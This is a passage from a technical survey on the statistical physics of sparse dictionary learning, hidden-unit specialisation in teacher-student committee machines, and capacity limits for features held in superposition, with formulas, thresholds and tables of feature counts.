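where $\theta$ is the effective fraction of free entries in $X$ and is larger than $p$. At $p=0.1$, $\theta$ is about 0.44 and the formula requires about 255 samples per feature. At $p=0.05$ it requires about 16. These figures aren't exact, because the assumption of replica symmetry is unstable here, but Sakata and Kabashima expect them to be upper limits on the number of samples needed.

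### What a Bayesian learner could do

A learner who knows how the data were generated can do better by averaging over all pairs $W$ and $X$, weighting each by its posterior probability. This gives the smallest possible mean squared error. *Phase Diagram and Approximate Message Passing for Blind Calibration and Dictionary Learning* (Krzakala, Mézard and Zdeborová, 2013) and *Phase transitions and sample complexity in Bayes-optimal matrix factorization* (Kabashima, Krzakala and colleagues, 2014) studied this case. Kabashima and colleagues say that the assumed distributions probably don't hold in any realistic problem but provide a well-defined benchmark.

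Knowing the distributions also simplifies the calculation, because the true matrices then look like a typical draw from the posterior. A draw's overlap with the truth therefore equals its overlap with another independent draw, a relation called the Nishimori identity. This identity rules out the instability in the previous calculation and leaves $q_W$ and $q_X$ as the only overlaps to track. The mean squared error is $1-q_W$ for the directions, relative to the variance of an entry of $W$, and $p-q_X$ for the strengths.

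To see how many samples this learner needs, add a little Gaussian noise of variance $\Delta$ and consider the posterior weight close to the truth. Each of the $mP$ observations contributes a factor of order $\Delta^{-1/2}$, the height of a narrow Gaussian. Each continuous unknown can vary only over a range of order $\Delta^{1/2}$. The total weight is therefore about

$$\Delta^{-(mP-mn-pnP)/2}.$$

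As the noise vanishes, this grows without limit if $P$ is above the counting bound and shrinks to zero if $P$ is below. In the replica formula, the weight of solutions with imperfect overlaps stays finite. The optimal error therefore drops to zero as soon as $P$ exceeds the counting bound, so the bound would be sufficient as well as necessary.

The same threshold applies if the learner already has a rough copy of $W$, provided the uncertainty in the copy stays much larger than the noise. If the learner knows $W$ exactly, the problem becomes compressed sensing, and $m>k$ is enough for any $P$.

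### Where message passing gets stuck

Averaging over the whole posterior directly would take far too long. Approximate message passing is faster. It stores an estimate and an uncertainty for every entry of $W$ and $X$. The algorithm uses its current estimate of $W$ to get noisy readings of the features from each hidden vector, and these readings improve its estimate of $X$. It then uses the new estimate of $X$ to get noisy readings of the entries of $W$, and repeats. Unlike a decoder that handles each feature separately, it uses its current estimates of the other active features.

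State evolution is a short set of equations meant to follow the algorithm's average progress in a very large system. Let

$$s=\frac1{\Delta+p-q_Wq_X},\qquad A=\frac mn\,q_W\,s,\qquad B=\frac Pn\,q_X\,s .$$

Here $1/s$ is the noise plus the part of the signal that the current estimates don't explain. One step replaces the overlaps by

$$q_W\leftarrow\frac{B}{1+B},\qquad q_X\leftarrow\mathbb E\big[\hat x(r)^2\big],\qquad r=x+\frac{z}{\sqrt A},$$

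where $x$ is a random feature strength, $z$ is standard normal noise, and $\hat x(r)$ is the average of $x$ given the reading $r$. Better directions raise $A$ and make the readings less noisy, and better readings raise $B$ and improve the directions.

Zero overlaps are a fixed point, since nothing in the data says which feature should come first. In practice the algorithm needs a tiny initial bias to break this symmetry, and the question is whether the bias grows. When the overlaps are small, the equations reduce to $q_W\approx(P/n)\,q_X/(\Delta+p)$ and $q_X\approx p^2(m/n)\,q_W/(\Delta+p)$. The overlaps grow if the product of the two coefficients exceeds 1, which means

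$$\frac Pn>\frac nm\Big(1+\frac\Delta p\Big)^2 .$$

Without noise, the condition is $mP>n^2$, whatever the sparsity. Noise with the same variance as the signal makes it four times as strict.

To find the best possible error, Kabashima and colleagues also started the equations near the true solution. If the two starting points lead to different fixed points, the one with the larger posterior weight gives the optimal error. For $m=n/2$ and no noise, the thresholds are:

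| Firing probability | Samples per feature, in principle | Samples per feature, message passing |
|---|---|---|
| approaching 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 1.25 | at least 2 |
| 0.2 | 1.67 | at least 2 |
| 0.3 | 2.5 | at least 2.5 |
| 0.4 | 5 | fails for any number |
| 0.5 or more | impossible | impossible |

This gives three regions. Exact recovery is impossible with fewer samples than the middle column lists. Between the two columns, the data determine the answer, but message passing doesn't find it. With enough samples for message passing, recovery is easy, at least in a very large system. The algorithm fails at $p=0.4$ because, at this width, it can't recover $X$ above $p\approx0.317$ even when given the exact $W$.

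Krzakala and colleagues explain the hard region with a potential, a function of the two errors whose highest point marks the optimal solution. Message passing climbs this function by the steepest route, so it stops at the first peak it reaches. In the hard region, a lower peak with large errors lies between the starting point and the highest peak. The region ends at the spinodal, the number of samples at which the lower peak disappears. The spinodal can be above $n/m$ samples per feature, since an algorithm that moves away from zero overlap may still stop at a peak further on. Other algorithms are widely expected to fail in the hard region too, but this has not been proved.

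The gap can be large when compression is strong. For $n=10{,}000$, $m=1000$ and $k=50$, the counting bound is about 10,500 samples, but message passing needs at least 100,000.

With a little noise, the results are almost the same, except that the error drops to order $\Delta$ instead of zero. With more noise, the jump disappears and message passing becomes optimal for every number of samples. At $m=n/2$ and $p=0.2$, this has already happened at $\Delta=0.01$, where the noise variance is 5 per cent of the signal variance.

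In practice the algorithm did not solve dictionary learning. When Krzakala and colleagues gave it a copy of $W$ with an initial error of about 1 or 10 per cent, its results approached the predictions as the system grew. But the deviations increased with the initial error, and the algorithm was unusable without such a copy. Kabashima and colleagues did not reach the predicted performance in all cases at practical sizes either. A few wrongly reconstructed columns of $X$ often spoiled the estimate of $W$, and another group's more robust implementation also fell short. Kabashima and colleagues blamed the algorithm's instability and the limited system sizes, and expected it to match the theory in very large systems.

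### Correlations that the equations leave out

Kabashima and colleagues had assumed, without proof, that the messages arriving at each unknown are independent. They pointed out that the replica method gave the same equations as their analysis of message passing, and that mathematicians had proved similar results for compressed sensing. But Maillard, Krzakala and colleagues (2021) showed in *Perturbative construction of mean-field equations in extensive-rank matrix factorization and denoising* that the equations are not exact. Three of the four researchers had also worked on the earlier analysis.

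The difficulty arises because the number of features grows in proportion to the dimension. Each entry of $WX$ is a sum of many small terms and is nearly Gaussian, but all $mP$ entries depend on the same $n(m+P)$ numbers. The earlier equations treat these entries as independent apart from the overlaps. The replica method and the message-passing analysis both left out the same correlations, so their agreement was weaker support than it seemed.

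Maillard and colleagues explain the error mainly through a symmetric version of the problem, in which one observes the frame operator $WW^\top$ plus noise and has to find $W$. They expand the logarithm of the posterior's normalising constant in powers of the interaction between the unknowns. Stopping at the second power gives back the earlier equations. The third power adds a term built from

$$\sum_{a,b,c}g_{ab}\,g_{bc}\,g_{ca},$$

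where, for Gaussian noise, $g$ is the difference between the observed matrix and its current estimate, divided by the noise variance, and $a$, $b$ and $c$ are three different hidden dimensions. If the entries of $g$ were independent with random signs, the products would mostly cancel. They are correlated, however, and the sum depends on the eigenvalues of $g$. It is generally as large as the terms that the earlier equations keep. For separate matrices $W$ and $X$, the missing terms begin at the fourth power.

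A case with a known answer confirms that the earlier equations are wrong. If the entries of $W$ are Gaussian, $W$ is unrecoverable, because rotating the coordinates of its rows changes neither $WW^\top$ nor the distribution of $W$. One can still denoise $WW^\top$, and integrals over rotations give the smallest possible error exactly. A rotation-invariant estimator achieves this error by keeping the eigenvectors of the observed matrix and shrinking its eigenvalues. In simulations with $m=3000$, its error matched the exact formula. The earlier equations are equivalent to denoising each entry of the matrix separately, which gives a larger error.

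The loss increases with $m/n$ and is small when there are many more features than dimensions, because the entries of $WW^\top$ are then almost independent. Including the third power improves the result considerably when $m/n$ is small. The earlier equations may therefore be more accurate for strongly compressed features, but this test covers only Gaussian directions in the symmetric problem.

### Attempts at a replacement

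*Statistical limits of dictionary learning* (2021) replaces the single-number overlaps with matrices of overlaps, with one row and one column for each feature, and works with their singular values. Maillard and colleagues describe the resulting formula as closed and conjectured to be exact, but note that nobody had solved it numerically for the cases of interest.

Pourkamali and Macris (2023), in *Bayesian Extensive-Rank Matrix Factorization with Rotational Invariant Priors*, derived explicit estimators for both factors when one factor is symmetric and any rotation leaves both distributions unchanged. Their simulations support the conjecture that these estimators are optimal. A sparse $X$ doesn't meet the rotation condition, because rotating it mixes zero and nonzero entries.

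Another approach treats the feature directions as patterns stored in an associative memory, since $WW^\top$ has the form of the Hebb rule. Camilli and Mézard (2022), in *Matrix factorization with neural networks*, used this to recover the patterns one at a time, removing each from the matrix before looking for the next, a procedure they call decimation. It can outperform the rotation-invariant estimator when the noise is weak, there are few patterns per dimension and the patterns' entries are, for example, all $\pm1$. But the search time grows exponentially with the dimension, and decimation fails at noise levels where partial denoising of the matrix is still possible.

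### A transition between denoising and factorisation

Barbier, Camilli and colleagues (2024) analyze the symmetric problem more fully in *On the phase diagram of extensive-rank symmetric matrix denoising beyond rotational invariance*. Their main example has entries of $\pm1$ and a signal strength $\lambda$, which is high when the noise is weak. They find a critical value of $\lambda$ at which the problem's behavior changes qualitatively.

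With a weaker signal, the best possible error is the same as for Gaussian entries, so knowing that the entries are $\pm1$ doesn't help. The rotation-invariant estimator achieves this error. One can remove some of the noise from $WW^\top$ but can't find the directions. With a stronger signal, the error falls below the Gaussian value, apparently in a jump, and the directions become recoverable up to their order and signs.

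Part of this is a theorem. Semerjian had proposed that the Gaussian error might be optimal for every distribution of entries with the same mean and variance, at every signal strength. Barbier and colleagues prove that this fails for discrete entries when the signal is strong enough. Each $\pm1$ entry holds $\ln2$ of information, so the data can't contain more than that about it, but the Gaussian formula for this information grows without limit as the noise vanishes and eventually exceeds $\ln2$.

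The evidence for the rest comes from Monte Carlo simulations and a non-rigorous calculation. The error simulations used 10, 20 and 40 dimensions, with half as many directions as dimensions. The error dropped more sharply as the system grew. But these systems are small, and they have no superposition because they have fewer directions than dimensions. Above the critical strength, runs that started without enough information about the true $W$ failed to reach the better solution, which again suggests a hard region.

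The new calculation also partly supports the old equations, because above the critical signal strength it gives equations that can also be derived with Sakata and Kabashima's replica approach. Barbier and colleagues conjecture that these equations are exact above the critical strength, and use the Gaussian formulas below it. Maillard and colleagues' test could not have revealed this, because Gaussian entries never reach the phase in which factorisation is possible.

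### Which thresholds still stand

The dispute does not affect the counting bound, because the bound uses neither replicas nor message passing, but the claim that a Bayesian learner can reach the bound depends on the disputed equations. The claim still looks plausible, since it concerns vanishing noise and nearly perfect overlaps, where the corresponding equations for the symmetric problem appear to be right. This is an extrapolation, however, because Barbier and colleagues' analysis does not cover a separate sparse matrix $X$.

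The message-passing threshold is less certain. It comes from following the equations upward from zero overlap, where the symmetric problem suggests that the missing correlations matter most. Maillard and colleagues state that the published state evolution doesn't describe the algorithm's behaviour even in an infinitely large system. The condition $mP>n^2$ is therefore an estimate, and finite size may not be the only reason the algorithm fell short of the predictions. The Monte Carlo results separately support a hard region in the symmetric problem, but they don't show how many samples dictionary learning would need to get past it.

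## When hidden units specialise in teacher-student networks

In dictionary learning, the learner starts with zero overlaps because the data contain no ranking of the features. A similar symmetry slows learning in a neural network whose hidden units start out alike. Physicists have studied it since the early 1990s in teacher-student models, where one network, the student, learns from examples labelled by another, the teacher. The student's hidden units specialise when each one switches from imitating the average of the teacher's hidden units to imitating a particular one.

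### The soft committee machine

The standard model has $N$ inputs and $K$ hidden units, and its output is

$$y=\frac1{\sqrt K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}g(w_i\cdot x).$$

The inputs are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, $g$ is the activation function, and each $w_i$ has length 1. The teacher has the same form, with perpendicular unit vectors $w_i^*$. Only the student's vectors change during training. In the older committee machine, each hidden unit outputs yes or no, and the network outputs the majority answer. This version is called "soft" because its units give graded outputs.

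Three overlaps describe the student. Number its units so that unit $i$ corresponds to teacher unit $i$, and write

$$R=w_i\cdot w_i^*,\qquad S=w_i\cdot w_j^*,\qquad C=w_i\cdot w_j\qquad(i\neq j).$$

In the unspecialised state, $R=S$, so every student unit resembles all the teacher units equally. In a specialised state, $R$ and $S$ differ, and in a perfect copy, $R=1$ and $S=C=0$. Swapping two student units never changes the output, so there are $K!$ equally good ways to match student units to teacher units. Specialisation selects one of these matchings, which breaks the permutation symmetry.

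Schwarze and Hertz described this transition in 1992 and 1993 for hidden units with threshold outputs. In these networks, the error drops abruptly at a critical number of examples. *Phase transitions in soft-committee machines* (Biehl et al., 1998) was the first paper to analyse the transition for a finite number of hidden units with graded outputs, trained on a fixed set of examples.

### Why specialisation needs enough data

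The calculation is short if training is a random process at high temperature. Let $E$ be half the squared error, summed over $P$ examples, and let the process visit each set of weights with probability proportional to $e^{-\beta E}$, where $1/\beta$ is the temperature. For small $\beta$ and a correspondingly large $P$, $E$ is close to $P\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the expected error on a new example. The network then settles where

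$$f=\alpha\varepsilon-s,\qquad \alpha=\frac{\beta P}{KN},$$

is smallest. Here $s$ is the logarithm, per weight, of the volume of weight space with the given overlaps. More data give the error more influence relative to the volume.

Oostwal, Straat and Biehl (2019), in *Hidden Unit Specialization in Layered Neural Networks*, use this limit to compare ReLU with sigmoidal units. With many hidden units, the student learns the teacher's average vector almost at once, because that vector has only $N$ entries. This sets $R+(K-1)S=1$ and leaves one free number, $\delta=R-S$. For ReLU units the error becomes

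$$\varepsilon=\frac14-\frac{\sqrt{1-\delta^2}+\delta\arcsin\delta}{2\pi}.$$

If a unit vector has overlap $\delta$ with a chosen direction, its other coordinates have squared length $1-\delta^2$, so the volume shrinks as $(1-\delta^2)^{N/2}$ and $s=\tfrac12\ln(1-\delta^2)$. Expanding both parts for small $\delta$ gives

$$f=\text{const}+\frac{\delta^2}{2}\Big(1-\frac{\alpha}{2\pi}\Big)+\Big(\frac14-\frac{\alpha}{48\pi}\Big)\delta^4+\dots$$

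A small specialisation reduces both the volume and the error, and the loss of volume outweighs the gain in accuracy until $\alpha$ reaches $2\pi$, so the best $\delta$ is zero below that value and positive above it. The last term is still positive at $\alpha=2\pi$, so $\delta$ rises continuously from zero, as the square root of the distance from the transition. It is about 0.33 when $\alpha$ is 10 per cent above the critical value.

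For $0<\alpha<2\pi$, then, extra examples do nothing for a large ReLU student. Its error stays at $1/4-1/(2\pi)\approx0.091$, down from 0.341 for random weights.

### Why sigmoidal units jump

For an S-shaped activation, $g(x)=1+\operatorname{erf}(x/\sqrt2)$, the same steps give

$$\varepsilon=\frac13-\frac{1-\delta}{\pi}-\frac2\pi\arcsin\frac\delta2\;\approx\;\frac13-\frac1\pi-\frac{\delta^3}{24\pi}.$$

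The reduction in error is now cubic in $\delta$, while the loss of volume is still quadratic. A little specialisation is therefore never better than none, however much data there are on this scale, but a lot of specialisation may be. At $\alpha\approx69.09$ the best $\delta$ jumps from zero to about 0.76.

| Activation | Hidden units | Critical $\alpha$ | Transition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoidal | 2 | 23.7 | continuous |
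| Sigmoidal | 5 | 46.6 | jump |
| Sigmoidal | very many | 69.09 | jump |
| ReLU | 2 | 6.1 | continuous |
| ReLU | 10 | 6.2 | continuous |
| ReLU | very many | $2\pi\approx6.28$ | continuous |

The sigmoidal network with two units is an exception because swapping its units turns $\delta$ into $-\delta$, which rules out a cubic term. The critical values of $\alpha$ aren't comparable between activations because multiplying $g$ by a constant rescales $\alpha$, but the kind of transition doesn't depend on that constant.

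With five sigmoidal units, a specialised local minimum already exists at $\alpha\approx44.3$, and the unspecialised minimum persists until about 62.8. The unspecialised minimum then becomes a state with $R<S$, which also generalises poorly and never disappears. With very many units, the unspecialised state remains a local minimum however large $\alpha$ becomes. Its error is about 0.015, less than a twentieth of the starting value, so most of the reduction in error happens without specialisation.

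ReLU networks also have a state that competes with the specialised one. Since $\max(0,x)=\max(0,-x)+x$, a student unit can point opposite to its teacher unit while the other units together supply the missing linear part. For very many units, this state has exactly the same error as the specialised one.

Oostwal and colleagues checked these results by simulating networks with 50 inputs and four hidden units at $\beta=1$, well outside the high-temperature limit. The simulations agreed qualitatively with the theory. But each run started with a slight bias toward one of the competing states, so the simulations show that both states persist but don't measure how often training finds the better one.

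The second Hermite coefficient $\mu_2$, the average of $g(z)(z^2-1)$ for a standard normal $z$, largely explains the difference between activations. The quadratic saving is $\mu_2^2\delta^2/2$, which vanishes for the sigmoidal function because that function is odd apart from a constant. ReLU and GELU are each $x/2$ plus an even function, so they have a quadratic saving and no cubic one. *Layered Neural Networks with GELU Activation, a Statistical Mechanics Analysis* (Richert, Straat and colleagues, 2023) finds that GELU's transitions are always continuous. GELU isn't convex, so convexity can't explain why the ReLU transition is continuous.

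### Lower temperatures and proofs

At high temperature, $\alpha$ mixes the number of examples with the noise in training. Afanah and Rosenow (2026), in *Continuous Specialization Transition in the Soft Committee Machine with ReLU Activation*, use the replica method to separate the two. For $K$ large but much smaller than $N$, the critical number of examples per weight is

$$\frac{P}{KN}=\frac{2\pi}{\beta}+\frac{\pi-2}{2}.$$

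The first term is the high-temperature result. The second remains at zero temperature because the student's output still varies among the networks that fit the data, and this variation acts like noise. At zero temperature, specialisation begins at about 0.57 examples per weight.

The transition stays continuous at every temperature, and $\delta$ again grows as a square root at any positive temperature, but solving the same equations at zero temperature gives a linear rise. For large sigmoidal networks, the replica calculation in *Statistical physics and practical training of soft-committee machines* (Ahr, Biehl and Urbanczik, 1999) still gives a jump. Afanah and Rosenow say they have not tested whether their replica-symmetric solution is stable.

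In *The committee machine*, Aubin, Maillard and colleagues (2018) proved the replica formulas for a two-layer committee machine under a technical assumption. They also built a message-passing algorithm that reaches the optimal error in polynomial time for a large range of parameters. In other regimes, a low error is achievable from the data, but the algorithm fails to reach it. They take this failure as strong evidence that no efficient algorithm can reach it, which makes these regimes a hard phase like the one in dictionary learning.

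### The plateau in training

In 1995 Saad and Solla, and separately Biehl and Schwarze, studied students that learn by gradient descent and see each example only once. When $N$ is large, the overlaps follow a small set of differential equations, with time measured in examples per input dimension.

The error typically falls fast, stays level for a long time and then falls again. On the level stretch, the plateau, the student is near a symmetric point where all its vectors coincide. For error-function units with free vector lengths, Saad and Solla's equations put this point at

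$$w_i\cdot w_j=\frac1{2K-1},\qquad w_i\cdot w_j^*=\frac1{\sqrt{K(2K-1)}}$$

for every $i$ and $j$, including $i=j$. Every student vector points along the sum of the teacher vectors, and the $K$ units do the work of one.

This point is a saddle. If a small difference $\delta_0$ between units grows exponentially at rate $\gamma$, it becomes large after a time of about $\ln(1/\delta_0)/\gamma$. Random starting vectors in $N$ dimensions differ in their overlaps by about $1/\sqrt N$, so from a random start the plateau lasts for a time proportional to $\ln N$.

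Oostwal and colleagues describe plateaus as the counterpart of the equilibrium transitions, but the match isn't exact. A student with an endless supply of fresh examples stays on a plateau because the gradient near the saddle is small, whereas the equilibrium student stays unspecialised because it has too few examples for specialisation to be favoured. *On-line Learning Dynamics in Layered Neural Networks with Arbitrary Activation Functions* (Citton, Richert and Biehl, 2024) extended the training equations to any activation by expanding it in Hermite polynomials. Citton, Richert and Biehl followed this in 2025 with an equilibrium analysis for arbitrary activations.

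In actual training, the initial weights can affect specialisation more than the activation function does. Goldt and colleagues reported in 2019 that sigmoidal students with surplus hidden units specialise and ReLU students do not. In *A Theory of Initialisation's Impact on Specialisation*, Jarvis, Lee and colleagues (2025) reversed this result by choosing initial weights that made a ReLU student specialise and kept a sigmoidal one from doing so.

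They explain this with a linear network of two hidden units that has to learn one input-output relation of strength $s$. For a unit with incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weight $h$, the imbalance $\lambda=h^2-\|w\|^2$ stays constant during training, and the unit learns at a rate that increases with

$$\sqrt{4s^2+\lambda^2}.$$

If one unit starts with a much larger imbalance than the other, it can learn the whole relation first, leaving nothing for the other to learn. This argument doesn't depend on the activation function. The equilibrium results therefore identify the competing states but not which one a particular training run reaches.

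### Networks as wide as their inputs

The results so far assume far fewer hidden units than inputs, but since 2025 physicists have also worked out the case where $K$ is a fixed fraction of $N$. *Statistical mechanics of extensive-width Bayesian neural networks near interpolation* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) treats generic activations and weight distributions, with about as many examples as weights. Specialisation again requires enough data, and practical training algorithms can have trouble reaching it. *Optimal generalisation and learning transition in extensive-width shallow neural networks near interpolation* (2025) shows that with less data, the student learns only nonlinear combinations of the teacher's weights. *Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) extends the theory to several layers, where specialisation spreads from the shallow layers to the deep ones and reaches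 some neurons before others.

Nguyen and Barbier (2026), in *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, let the teacher's units differ in importance. Unit $i$ has output weight $v_i$, and the squares of the output weights add up to 1. With label noise of variance $\sigma^2$, the best possible student can recover unit $i$ only if

$$\frac PN\cdot\frac{v_i^2}{\sigma^2+\varepsilon}$$

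exceeds a threshold that depends on the activation. The error $\varepsilon$ appears in the denominator because the parts of the teacher that the student hasn't learned act as extra noise. As $P$ grows, the units cross the threshold one after another, the most important first, and each overlap jumps from zero to a definite value. These are jumps because the theory assumes $\mu_2=0$, the same condition that produced the jump in large sigmoidal committee machines.

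The effective width $K_c$ is the number of units above the threshold. If the output weights fall as $i^{-b}$ with $b>1/2$, then $K_c$ grows as $(P/N)^{1/(2b)}$ until it reaches $K$, and the error is of order $K_cN/P$ both before and after that point. When $b=1$, quadrupling the data doubles the number of learnable units.

This affects how wide a student should be. Nguyen and Barbier used the Adam optimiser to train students on a teacher with 100 hidden units and 200 inputs. At a fixed number of examples, the test error rose once the student was wider than a critical width $K_c$, because the surplus units fitted directions that the data could not determine. For students with a width near $K_c$, the test error followed the predicted scaling laws up to a small gap.

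The derivation isn't rigorous. Its predictions matched Monte Carlo simulations, but those simulations started with the learnable units already at the teacher's values, so they test whether the specialised state is stable and provide little evidence about how hard it is to find.

Afanah and Rosenow (2025), in *Unified Description of Learning Dynamics in the Soft Committee Machine*, reach a different conclusion for ReLU units. They find that the transition near $2\pi$ disappears when the teacher's width is a fixed fraction of $N$, and the error falls smoothly. They use the annealed approximation, which is exact only at high temperature. The two results may also conflict less than they seem to. The quadratic part of a ReLU teacher's output depends only on the space that its perpendicular vectors span, and a student this wide overlaps that space by chance. The student's error can therefore fall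 gradually without any of its units matching a particular teacher unit.

### Specialised and monosemantic units

A monosemantic unit responds to a single feature, and a specialised unit seems a natural candidate. *Revenge of Monosemanticity* (Abedsoltan, Boix-Adsera and colleagues, 2026) draws the connection most directly. It cites the alignment of student neurons with teacher neurons as an earlier case of specialisation, then measures specialisation and monosemanticity separately.

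Their inputs came from 25 clusters in 60 dimensions, and the target depended on a single coordinate that differed from cluster to cluster. The network had 4,096 hidden units and received no cluster labels. They counted a unit as specialised if its weight vector lay almost entirely in the plane spanned by one cluster's centre and its predictive direction, and a specialised unit as monosemantic if more than half of its squared activation, summed over clusters, came from that cluster.

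With GELU units, 78 per cent of the active units were specialised, but only 46 per cent of those were monosemantic. The figures were 16 and 66 per cent with ReLU units, and 44 and 96 per cent with ReGLU units, which multiply a linear function by a ReLU gate. So a unit can have the right weights and still fire on many other clusters. In the soft committee machine, such broad activation is unavoidable, because a ReLU unit without a bias is active on half of all Gaussian inputs however well it matches its teacher unit.

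Jarvis and colleagues also distinguish a specialised unit from one that only a single interpretable feature activates. In the physicists' sense, a unit is specialised if it accounts for all the variance of one feature while the others stay inactive. Their extreme case of specialised representation is Golden Gate Claude, a 2024 demonstration in which Anthropic made its language model fixate on the Golden Gate Bridge. The example is awkward because Anthropic amplified a direction that a sparse autoencoder had found, not a single hidden unit.

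The comparison with superposition is looser still. Both theories involve permutation symmetry, but in the toy model the features are interchangeable, and the symmetry breaks when a narrow network drops some of them. In the committee machine the hidden units are interchangeable, and the symmetry breaks as the amount of data increases. The committee machine also does not require a bottleneck, since student and teacher have the same width, or sparsity, since all the teacher's units contribute to the same output.

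An unspecialised unit isn't in superposition either, because the student has learned only the teacher's average vector. The details of the individual teacher units are missing, whereas a decoder can often separate feature directions that overlap in superposition. Rotating the toy model's hidden layer leaves its loss unchanged, so its theory is about directions, unlike the committee machine's, which is about individual neurons.

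The comparison does predict an effect of data that the superposition hypothesis alone doesn't imply. Abedsoltan and colleagues prove that, in a simplified setting, a network that can specialise needs a number of examples that grows only polynomially with the number of clusters. For methods that learn one low-dimensional representation for all the data, the number grows faster than any polynomial. In their experiments, with one or two clusters, such a method did about as well as the network, but it fell behind as clusters were added. If monosemantic units in larger models arise in the same way, they should be scarce when there is too little data, even in a very wide network.

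Some evidence suggests that hidden units can mix features even when there are enough units to separate them. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) describes a network with 16 neurons for eight logical clauses, in which training still produced overlapping codes. The proposed explanation is that overlapping solutions far outnumber separate ones, so gradient descent is likely to reach an overlapping one and stay there. Lecomte and colleagues showed mathematically that random starting weights can make neurons respond to several features even when neurons outnumber features, a result summarised in *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024). Shi and colleagues point out that rotating a set of perpendicular feature directions mixes the features in every neuron but keeps the directions perpendicular.

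A test closer to superposition needs a student narrower than its teacher, which Oostwal and colleagues left for later work. *Sparse Transformer* (2026) includes such a case, but has no theory to predict the outcome. The teacher is one layer of a language model, with 8,192 sparsely active neurons, and the student has 1,024 neurons with no sparsity constraint. With an eighth as many neurons, the student could not match the teacher's units one to one. It still copied the layer fairly accurately, with a normalised squared error of 0.078 after 50,000 training steps.

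## How many features fit at a given sparsity

The minimum width a student needs to keep its teacher's features depends on how many features fit into a given width. All the solved cases give a bound on this number, but some express it as a critical width and others as a limit on the number of active features $k$. Setting $k=pn$ and solving for $n$ converts both into the largest number of features that a layer of width $m$ can hold when each feature fires with probability $p$. The examples below use $m=1000$, with $p=0.01$ and $p=0.001$.

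### Inverting the earlier laws

Two of the limits don't depend on $p$. A linear network keeps $m$ features, and opposite pairs hold $2m$ features without error when only one feature is active.

In the theory of Guo and colleagues, a network gives every feature a direction once its width exceeds about $k\ln(n/k)$. Since $n/k=1/p$, this inverts to $n=m/(p\ln(1/p))$, or about 22,000 and 145,000 features. The cruder balance, which equates the cost of one represented feature with the cost of one dropped feature, gives twice as many:

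$$n=\frac{2m}{p\ln(1/p)},$$

or about 43,000 and 290,000. Both results use the small-noise formula for the loss. Minimising the Gaussian model's loss numerically lowers the limit to about 17,000 and 109,000. For extremely sparse data, the constant in front of $m/(p\ln(1/p))$ tends to about 0.77 in that model.

Support recovery is much more demanding. With random directions, 0-or-1 features and a threshold of one half, the Gaussian estimate $m=8k\ln n$ allows about 1,700 and 13,000 features. The theorems of Ivanitskiy and colleagues guarantee fewer. With a 1 per cent failure rate and the smallest coherence the Welch bound permits, their theorem for random inputs gives about 1,000 and 4,500, so it guarantees essentially no superposition at $p=0.01$. Their worst-case limit for equiangular frames gives about 1,600 and 9,600 if 99 per cent of inputs must stay within the permitted number of active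 features.

### The threshold for convex decoding

For random Gaussian directions, Donoho and Tanner (2005), in *Counting faces of randomly-projected polytopes when the projection radically lowers dimension*, found the exact constant in the threshold for convex decoding, which picks the consistent input with the smallest sum of absolute values. When $n$ is much larger than $m$, the decoder recovers typical inputs exactly if

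$$m>2k\ln\frac nm,$$

and fails if $m$ is smaller, apart from corrections that vanish in the limit. With $k=pn$, the boundary is at about 17,500 features for $p=0.01$ and 107,000 for $p=0.001$.

The proof represents non-negative inputs whose strengths add up to 1 as a simplex with one corner for each feature. An input with $k$ active features lies on a face with $k$ corners. The matrix $W$ projects this simplex into $m$ dimensions, and the decoder recovers every input on a face if that face stays on the surface of the projected shape. Decoding fails if the face ends up in the interior, because other inputs with no larger sum then produce the same hidden vector. The success rate is therefore the fraction of faces that stay on the surface.

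If every face must survive, the constant 2 becomes $2e$, and the logarithm changes slightly. The resulting formula gives about 14,000 and 64,000 features, which is somewhat too high because the formula approaches the true threshold from above.

Trained directions aren't random, so the threshold for Gaussian matrices may not apply to them. In *Observed Universality of Phase Transitions in High-Dimensional Geometry* (2009), Donoho and Tanner solved nearly three million decoding problems with eight other kinds of matrix, including randomly chosen rows of a Hadamard matrix. Half of the problems used non-negative strengths drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, as in the toy model. The transitions fell close to the Gaussian curve, with small but statistically detectable differences that shrank as the problems grew. However, they chose all of these matrices without reference to the data. Convex decoding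 would fail at any width if two features shared a direction.

### An entropy bound for any decoder

A more general limit comes from counting information. The set of active features is a list of $n$ independent yes-or-no answers, which contains $nH(p)$ bits, where

$$H(p)=p\log_2\frac1p+(1-p)\log_2\frac1{1-p}.$$

As Shi and colleagues note, a finite width alone doesn't limit how many messages a layer can distinguish, because a single real number can have infinitely many digits. If each hidden number lies between $-R$ and $R$ and values closer than $\delta$ are indistinguishable, it can carry at most $q=\log_2(1+2R/\delta)$ bits. A decoder that nearly always identifies the active set therefore needs

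$$n\lesssim\frac{qm}{H(p)} .$$

With 8 bits per number, this allows about 99,000 features at $p=0.01$ and 700,000 at $p=0.001$. Recording each active feature's strength to 8 bits as well would lower these figures to about 50,000 and 410,000.

The bound holds for every encoder and decoder, but it doesn't show that any practical decoder comes close to it. At the convex threshold, the active set contains only 1.4 bits per hidden number for $p=0.01$ and 1.2 bits for $p=0.001$.

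### Why the answers differ

| Limit for $m=1000$ | Law, with $k=pn$ | $p=0.01$ | $p=0.001$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear network | $n=m$ | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Opposite pairs | $n=2m$ | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Active set, guaranteed for 99% of random inputs | $k=m\left(\frac{1}{8\ln(200n)}-\frac{\mu}{6}\right)$ | 1,000 | 4,500 |
| Active set, worst-case limit | $k_{\max}=\lfloor\lceil1/\mu\rceil/2\rfloor$ | 1,600 | 9,600 |
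| Active set, Gaussian estimate | $m=8k\ln n$ | 1,700 | 13,000 |
| Full representation, numerical | Gaussian model | 17,000 | 109,000 |
| Full representation, small noise | $n=m/(p\ln(1/p))$ | 22,000 | 145,000 |
| Full representation, crude balance | $n=2m/(p\ln(1/p))$ | 43,000 | 290,000 |
| Exact strengths, convex decoding | $m=2k\ln(n/m)$ | 17,500 | 107,000 |
| Active set, any decoder, 8 bits per number | $n=8m/H(p)$ | 99,000 | 700,000 |

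Much of the spread in these limits comes from different definitions of holding a feature. A network at the limit of full representation has a direction for every feature, but at $p=0.01$ it outputs zero for roughly half of the active features. The limits for recovering the exact active set are several times lower because all $n$ outputs must be right at the same time.

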